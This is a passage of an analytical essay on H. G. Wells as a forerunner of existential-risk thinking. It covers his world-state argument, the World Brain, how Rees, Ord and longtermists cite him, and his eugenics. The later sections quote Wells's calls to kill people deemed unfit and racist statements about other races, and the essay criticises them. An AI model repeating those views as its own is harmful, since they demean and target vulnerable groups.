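3. Separate nations threaten each other with war, so each of them piles up bombs and is tempted to use them first.
4. Only a single government can take the bombs from everybody, so nations must pool their sovereignty.

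The handbag bomb has not arrived, because it requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and so far only states have produced enough of either. If it did arrive, a world state would still have to deal with it, because ending war between nations would not disarm a small group of malcontents.

Wells's argument also doesn't show that a world state was necessary, since the rulers at Brissago could have put Carolinum alone under a common authority and kept their countries. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. Nuclear-armed states have also avoided full-scale war with each other, probably in part because each fears retaliation. But that record is weaker evidence against Wells than it looks, because if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of reaching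 2026 without one would still be 0.99^77, or about 46 per cent.

### From the League of Nations to *The Open Conspiracy*

During the First World War Wells campaigned for a league of nations. *In the Fourth Year* (1918) argued that it should have the power to limit every country's armaments. The League that opened in 1920 had no such power, and Wells ridiculed it in the 1921 preface as a "poor little League of (Allied) Nations" that left out the United States, Russia and most of the world's subject peoples. He suggested that the war had perhaps been too small or too slow to give people the moral shock they needed.

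A world state that only a catastrophe could produce would come too late to prevent that catastrophe, so Wells needed another way to change people's minds, and he tried history. *The Outline of History*, which appeared in fortnightly parts from November 1919 and as a book in 1920, covers the period from the formation of the earth to the First World War. It sold more than two million copies. Wells answered its critics in *The New Teaching of History*, where he attributed its success to a widespread desire for "all history as one story". He hoped that people who learned a common history would feel less need to fight for separate nations.

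The book contains his best-known sentence, that human history becomes "more and more a race between education and catastrophe". WIST (2020), a website that traces quotations, finds it in the second volume of the 1921 edition. It also lists a longer version, beginning "Civilization is in a race", which people attribute to Wells without a source. Roads to the Great War (2021), a blog about the First World War, prints the passage that follows the original sentence, in which Wells says that catastrophe has already won, at least to the extent of bringing about that war. The blog also quotes his warning that war, unless people end it, "will certainly end human society".

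Education in general is a poor remedy, since Germany, France and Britain were among the best-schooled countries in the world when they went to war in 1914. Wells wanted education that would make people loyal to humanity as a whole. In *The Open Conspiracy*, Wells (1928) presents this loyalty as a modern religion. He argues that every community depends on a minority who put something larger ahead of themselves, and that the old faiths no longer convince such people. He wanted them to find each other, spread the idea of a world commonweal openly, and gradually take over the work of governments.

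He also dropped the faith in human destiny he professed in 1902, writing, "It is opportunity and not destiny we face." He said the book was about whether the human species "is to live or die", and that people could still be "degraded or extinguished" like any other animal. Szilard read it the year it came out and travelled to London in 1929 to meet Wells.

### Could a world state become a tyranny?

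Unlike an ordinary tyranny, a tyrannical world state would leave people nowhere to flee, and there would be no other countries to defeat or outlast it. Immanuel Kant worried in 1795 that a single universal power would end in a soulless despotism. If such a despotism were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Wells's critics could find plenty to object to in *The World Set Free*. King Egbert of England's secretary asks whether the new government will hold elections, and the king replies that "the governed will show their consent by silence". The governing council later lets every adult on earth vote, but members serve for life unless voters recall them, and the council itself recommended 27 of the first 50 people elected. In a scene Wells tells as a joke against politicians, a new member from India asks how to introduce a bill and learns that nobody introduces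 bills.

The historian W. Warren Wagar called *The Open Conspiracy* the most important book of the twentieth century, but he too complained that nothing in it ensured that the world's managers would tolerate criticism. "Who would guard the guardians?" he asked. Partington (2002), in *Book Review*, quotes this and answers it from Wells's later book *Phoenix* (1942), in which Wells proposed separate world bodies for separate tasks, with none in charge of the others. A world jury would sit above them, with further juries for nations, localities and professions, and opinion polls would have legal standing. Partington thinks that properly chosen juries could represent the public without elections.

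Wells gave a different answer in his novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), which includes a chapter called "The Tyranny of the Second Council". A dictatorship of airmen and technicians suppresses religion and dissent for decades, until a better-educated generation dismisses it without bloodshed. Wells treats the tyranny as an unpleasant stage that education will end. In 1940 he also drafted a declaration of human rights to bind any future government.

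The juries and the separate bodies are safeguards on paper, but a council that held all the bombs could ignore a jury, and Wells never explains who would stop it. His faith in the next generation is even less reassuring, because the same council would run the schools. George Orwell's essay "Wells, Hitler and the World State" (1941) pointed out that Nazi Germany already had much of what Wells admired, including planning, aeroplanes and state support for science.

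### The World Brain

By the mid-1930s Wells had decided that one history book was not enough. In November 1936 he returned to the Royal Institution to propose a permanent world encyclopaedia. He developed the idea at a congress in Paris and on an American lecture tour in 1937, and collected the talks in *World Brain* (1938).

A permanent editorial staff would compile the encyclopaedia from new work sent in by universities and research institutes worldwide. The staff would choose extracts and summaries, get leading specialists to approve them, and keep revising them. In 1936 Wells still pictured a row of volumes in a home or public library. By the next year he had learned about microfilm, which stores tiny photographs of pages. A piece of film about an inch long, weighing little more than a letter, could go anywhere by post, and a student could project the page onto a screen at home. Librarians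 could keep complete copies in Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa, so that no single war or accident could destroy the whole.

Those copies would help people recover from a disaster, but Wells mainly hoped the encyclopaedia would help prevent one. He gave the peace settlement of 1919 as an example. He thought the knowledge needed for a wise settlement had perhaps existed, but it was scattered among specialists, and nobody had put it together where statesmen and voters could use it. An encyclopaedia would give everyone "a common interpretation of reality", and he saw no hope of lasting peace without that.

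This explains governments' blunders better than their wars. Two countries can agree on where an oilfield lies and still go to war over it. Wikipedia, which is free and constantly revised, has given the world something close to Wells's encyclopaedia since 2001, and wars have continued. Wells could fairly object that Wikipedia has no official place in schools or governments, whereas his encyclopaedia would have had one.

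That official place worries W. Boyd Rayward, a historian of information science. In a 1999 reassessment of the World Brain, he argued that Wells's plan belongs to a way of thinking that involves social repression and control. He also doubted that knowledge can be assembled by experts into one agreed body. Wells's wording supports the first charge, since he described the encyclopaedia as spreading over the globe like "a system of mental control".

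In the same sentence, though, Wells says that it would direct people "without tyranny", and elsewhere in the book he rejects dictators and class rule. He wanted the contents open to everyone and always under revision, which answers the suspicion that he wanted to hide knowledge. But the editors would still decide what counts as knowledge, and scattering copies around the world would not limit that power, because each copy would contain the same approved text. Wikipedia manages with volunteers who argue in public, and Wells could have allowed rival editions, but his purpose was to create a "common interpretation".

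### The last two warnings

In *The Fate of Homo Sapiens* (1939), Wells argues that inventions have changed the conditions of human life much faster than people have changed their habits, and that a species in that position must adapt or perish. Since people breed too slowly for natural selection to help, as he had argued in 1894, they would have to adapt through education. He then goes through the religions and governments of the day, from the Catholic Church to Soviet communism, and finds none of them equal to the task. He concludes that nature has no more "bias in favour of man" than it had in favour of the ichthyosaur, a marine reptile that died out in the age of the dinosaurs.

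The book still leaves humanity a narrow way out. In the opening chapters of *Mind at the End of Its Tether* (1945), Wells says there is none. He was 79 and ill, and the book came out a few months after Hiroshima, but he blames an unknown power he calls the Antagonist, which has turned against life, rather than the bomb. He offers no evidence for this power that a reader could check. His 1939 argument was at least about things people could observe and perhaps change. The later chapters of the 1945 book are calmer and allow that a small, adaptable minority might survive.

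Wells expects another animal to replace humanity. It may come from an entirely different stock or descend directly from people, but he says it "will certainly not be human". A successor descended from people would contradict his own 1894 reading of the fossils, and its arrival would not be human extinction.

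## How later writers cite Wells, and the problem of his eugenics

Wells died in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. When existential risk became an academic subject in the 2000s, some who wrote about it looked for predecessors and found him. They mostly quote the 1894 essay and the 1902 lecture, usually only a few sentences from each.

### What later writers take from him

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of existential risk studies, take their epigraph from the essay. It is Wells's joke that if a story-writer put such a probability into a tale, every reviewer in London would call it impossible. The choice fits their view of Wells, since they place him among the writers of speculative fiction and say his two essays on extinction draw "as much on his literary imagination as his scientific method". They also repeat Bostrom's warning about a "good-story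 bias", by which exciting disasters draw attention away from dull ones that are more likely.

That judgment is fair to the man-eating octopus but less fair to the argument from fossils, which is ordinary natural history with some mistakes and does not depend on any of the four dangers. Specialists now take plague the most seriously of the four, and it is the one Wells developed least as a story.

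The astronomer Martin Rees opened a 2014 lecture on catastrophic risk, printed in the New Statesman, with Wells's 1902 list of dangers. Rees quotes Wells's hopeful lines first, then the dangers, and says that Wells "wasn't an optimist". Wells had listed the dangers first, followed by his act of faith and then the hopeful lines. Rees leaves out the act of faith, so his audience heard Wells's reassurance as a warning. He also omits the cooling of the sun, the one danger Wells thought was bound to happen.

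Wells's 1902 list is an odd choice for Rees's purpose. Rees goes on to say that natural threats are no worse for us than they were for the Neanderthals, and that the dangers people create are now far larger, but Wells's list includes almost no dangers created by people. *The World Set Free* would have served Rees better. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* credits that novel with what is arguably the first discussion of the existential risk from atomic weapons.

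Toby Ord (2020) is more generous to Wells. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure*, he says people only began to ask whether humanity would survive in about 1900, when Wells "gave a brilliant lecture about ways that humanity might fail". This date is far too late. Moynihan finds naturalists speculating about human extinction in the 1750s, and a Russian prince, Vladimir Odoevsky, imagining in 1844 that humanity would deliberately blow itself up. In a timeline adapted from his book *X-Risk*, Moynihan doesn't mention Wells, and credits J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal with the first coherent synthesis of these ideas, around 1930. Wells wasn't first, but he presented human extinction to newspaper readers as a plain inference from the fossil record, and that probably deserves a mention.

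Ord credits Wells with seeing that humanity might fail. But he thinks the journalist Jonathan Schell was the first to explain, in the 1980s, why losing everyone would be so much worse than losing almost everyone, an idea that longtermism depends on.

### Wells and longtermism, claim by claim

The philosopher William MacAskill bases his case for longtermism on three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better (quoted in Plant's review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*). MacAskill concludes, among other things, that people should work to prevent an early extinction.

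Some rough arithmetic shows how the premises lead there. Ord puts the number of people who have ever lived at about a hundred billion, and the life of a typical species at about a million years, of which humanity has used 200,000. Suppose that it lasts the other 800,000 years, with 100 million births a year, which is somewhat below the present rate. Then

800,000 × 100,000,000 = 80 trillion

more people will be born, or 800 for every person who has lived so far. If so, lowering the chance of extinction today by one in a million would be worth 80 million lives on average. A critic can accept this sum and still reject the conclusion, on the ground that nobody is harmed by never being born.

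Wells came closest to the premise about size. He told his audience in 1902 that all the past is "but the beginning of a beginning" and that progress would go on "forever", though he gave no figures and admitted that he had no proof. He refused to believe in extinction because he expected the future to be so great, whereas Ord sees the greatness of the future as a reason to prevent extinction.

In the lecture, Wells never says that future people matter as much as present ones. His complaint that "the future has no rights" against property and old agreements may suggest this, but he was mostly talking about judging acts by their results. Hear This Idea quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who had already in 1874 called human extinction "the greatest of conceivable crimes from a Utilitarian point of view", imagining that everybody refused to have children. Wells didn't take up this moral argument,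 and in *Anticipations* he plainly contradicts its premise, because he doesn't think that even the people then alive matter equally.

Wells changed his mind about whether anyone can improve the future. His 1902 lecture described a fixed future, which left little room for improvement, but by 1928 he was writing of "opportunity and not destiny", a view that a longtermist could accept.

The comparison is most likely to mislead when it comes to the conclusion that preventing extinction is a priority. Wells acted as if he believed this, spending much of his last thirty years trying to prevent a war that he thought might destroy the species, but his reasons were different. Ord describes a test that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace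 and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second destroys the whole future.

Wells never made that comparison in the essay, the lecture or his later warnings. He wanted to save civilisation and the people living in it, and extinction was the worst thing that might happen to them. In *The World Set Free*, an atomic war frightens the survivors into building a better world. Longtermists could agree that such a war would matter less than extinction if humanity recovered. But they would hardly treat it as a useful lesson, since nobody could know beforehand that anyone would survive.

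### The last chapter of *Anticipations*

Anyone who calls Wells a forerunner of longtermism also has to consider which people he wanted to exist in the future. The last chapter of *Anticipations* proposes a programme of eugenics, changing the inherited traits of the human population by controlling who has children. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton had started the eugenics movement with a book in 1883.

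Wells expected a class of capable, educated people, whom he called the New Republicans, to take over running the world. They would have to deal with the "people of the abyss", the poor who had no "evident function in the social organism". Richard Gunderman, a professor of radiology, quotes Wells's chapter on them at length in a hostile essay for Econlib. The New Republicans would encourage "beautiful and strong bodies, clear and powerful minds" and prevent "base and servile types" from having children. They would also use an opiate to kill people whose whole conduct showed them unfit for freedom, rather than imprison them, because the New Republicans would have "an ideal that will make killing worth the while".

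Other passages are as bad. Wells says that people with hereditary diseases or an incurable craving for drink would live "only on sufferance", on condition that they had no children, and that the New Republicans would not hesitate to kill them if they abused that sufferance. Near the end of the book, he says that the world is not a charitable institution and that the "black, and brown, and dirty-white, and yellow people" who do not meet the new needs of efficiency "will have to go".

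Wells wrote all this as a forecast, but that gives his defenders only a weak defence, because he presents the killers as braver and more clear-sighted than his contemporaries. He also later called the book "the keystone to the main arch of my work".

Gunderman makes a good logical objection. Wells claims Darwin's authority, but in Darwin's theory the fit are those who leave the most descendants, and Wells complains that the poor leave too many. His ranking of people therefore comes from him, not from nature. Wells had made much the same point in 1894 about small, prolific animals.

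The programme might also have made human extinction slightly more likely. People differ in their resistance to disease, which is one reason no plague has ever killed everyone. Rulers who bred humanity towards a single type, and killed those who didn't fit it, would reduce that variety. Wells had warned of a plague that could kill everyone, but he doesn't seem to have noticed that the programme could increase that risk.

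A few months after *Anticipations* appeared, Wells told the Royal Institution that one could foresee "a deliberate improvement of the blood and character of the race". By "the race" he probably meant humanity, though a little earlier he had singled out "the mass of white population" as the people whose education and efficiency would rise. The lecture doesn't mention killing or sterilising anyone. He included eugenics in a list of reasons for hope, after he had dismissed the dangers, and did not offer it as a defence against extinction.

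### From the samurai to *The Rights of Man*

Wells soon began to retreat from eugenics, though unevenly. In *Mankind in the Making* (1903) he argued that nobody knew enough to breed better people. Health, for example, is a balance between many qualities, and two healthy parents may pass on qualities that combine badly in their child. The writer G. K. Chesterton, who detested eugenics, thought this argument unanswerable and said Wells deserved a medal as "the Eugenist who destroyed Eugenics".

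Chesterton was too kind to Wells. In 1904, replying to a lecture by Galton, Wells said that the hope of improving humanity lay in "the sterilization of failures" and not in choosing successful people to breed. But his argument against choosing successful people also counts against sterilization. If nobody can say which inherited qualities make a success, nobody can say which ones make a failure, except perhaps for a few clearly hereditary diseases.

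*A Modern Utopia* (1905) describes a world state on a twin of the earth. It has "no lethal chambers", Wells says, although it kills babies born with severe deformities or diseases. Couples must meet standards of health, age and income before they may have children, and the state then pays the mothers. If a couple has a child without qualifying, the state looks after the child and charges them for it. If they do so twice, or pass on a serious disease, the state takes an "absolutely effectual guarantee", presumably sterilisation, that they won't do it again.

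An order called the samurai governs this world. Any reasonably healthy and intelligent man or woman over 25 may join by qualifying and keeping a strict rule of life. Members give up alcohol, tobacco and betting, and spend at least a week every year alone in the wilderness. Nearly all the judges, doctors, legislators and senior officials come from the order. This is an improvement on *Anticipations* because membership is voluntary and not hereditary, but everyone else still has very little say in how they are governed.

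Wells's opinions on race had changed more. He now held that every individual is unique and that classes of things are rough conveniences of the mind, so it makes no sense to judge a person by a racial average. He devoted a chapter of *A Modern Utopia* to attacking race prejudice. Yet he also wrote there that if a race really were inferior in every way, a utopia would have to exterminate it. His only objection to this was that he doubted any such race existed.

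In *The Rights of Man* (1940) he removed this loophole. His draft declaration gives everyone, whatever their race or colour, the same rights, including rights to food, medical care and education. It forbids mutilating or sterilising anyone without their free consent. The New Republicans of 1901 could have carried out hardly any of their programme under it. These rights don't depend on how useful a person is, a protection that *Anticipations* lacked.

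This later work shows that Wells changed his mind about what a government may do to people, but it doesn't make the earlier chapter harmless. It came almost forty years later, when Nazi Germany had already sterilised several hundred thousand people.

### Have historians of existential risk avoided eugenics?

In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's *X-Risk*, Harper (2021) complains that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book. He thinks the omission is deliberate. He says human extinction was a favourite subject of the eugenics movement, and that Moynihan covers this up with phrases such as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution", which is how Moynihan describes Haldane's ideas.

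Harper gives many examples from Britain. The physician Caleb Saleeby declared in 1909 that "eugenics is going to save the world". The writer Anthony Ludovici said in 1926 that the survival of human life "in a desirable form" was at stake. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics "humanity will gradually destroy itself".

He does not name Wells, who would have been a strong example. Within a few months, Wells published both his plan for killing people he considered unfit and his list of ways the world might end. He later wrote a popular textbook, *The Science of Life*, with Julian Huxley and his own son.

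Moynihan's published timeline gives Harper some support. It credits Haldane and Bernal with ideas about "bioenhancement" and notes that fears of degeneration eclipsed fears of extinction after Darwin. But it leaves out the important fact that many of those who feared degeneration wanted to stop other people from having children. Harper has little evidence, beyond the choice of words, that Moynihan left this out on purpose.

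Harper is less convincing about how closely the two subjects are connected. Most of his examples concern the decline of civilisation or of the British upper classes, not human extinction. The statistician Ronald Fisher, for instance, asked in 1926 whether eugenics could solve the "decay of civilizations". Wells's own writing also counts against a close link, because his 1894 argument that extinction was possible relied only on fossils, not on eugenics. Harper shows that a number of people held both ideas and that eugenicists used the language of survival to make their case sound urgent, but he doesn't show that worrying about extinction leads to eugenics or came from it.

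The obvious reply to Harper is that the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on eugenics. An engineered plague that killed everyone would be terrible whatever anyone thinks about heredity, and Parfit gives every life equal weight in his comparison of the two wars. Harper himself calls preventing extinction a laudable aim, and he dismisses as hyperbolic Torres's claim that Bostrom's philosophy contains the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe.

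This reply works for human extinction in the strict sense. It works less well for the other part of existential risk, the loss of humanity's potential, because someone then has to say what humanity ought to become. Some cases are easy, such as permanent tyranny, which people can object to without a theory of better and worse people. But Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk also listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will have more children until the species becomes less intelligent. He expected genetic engineering to arrive before this could matter much, but it is recognisably Wells's worry about the people of the abyss. It entered the field through the wider definition of existential risk, which includes lost potential as well as extinction.

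Harper also objects that a small and wealthy elite pays for much of this research. On this point the samurai, who answered mostly to each other, are a more useful warning than the New Republicans. People who haven't been born can't vote or complain, so somebody living has to speak for them, and whoever does can claim a very large number of silent supporters. Parents and courts speak for young children in much the same way, and the law limits what they may do. Longtermists could accept similar limits, such as a parliamentary committee that represents future generations and answers to present voters.
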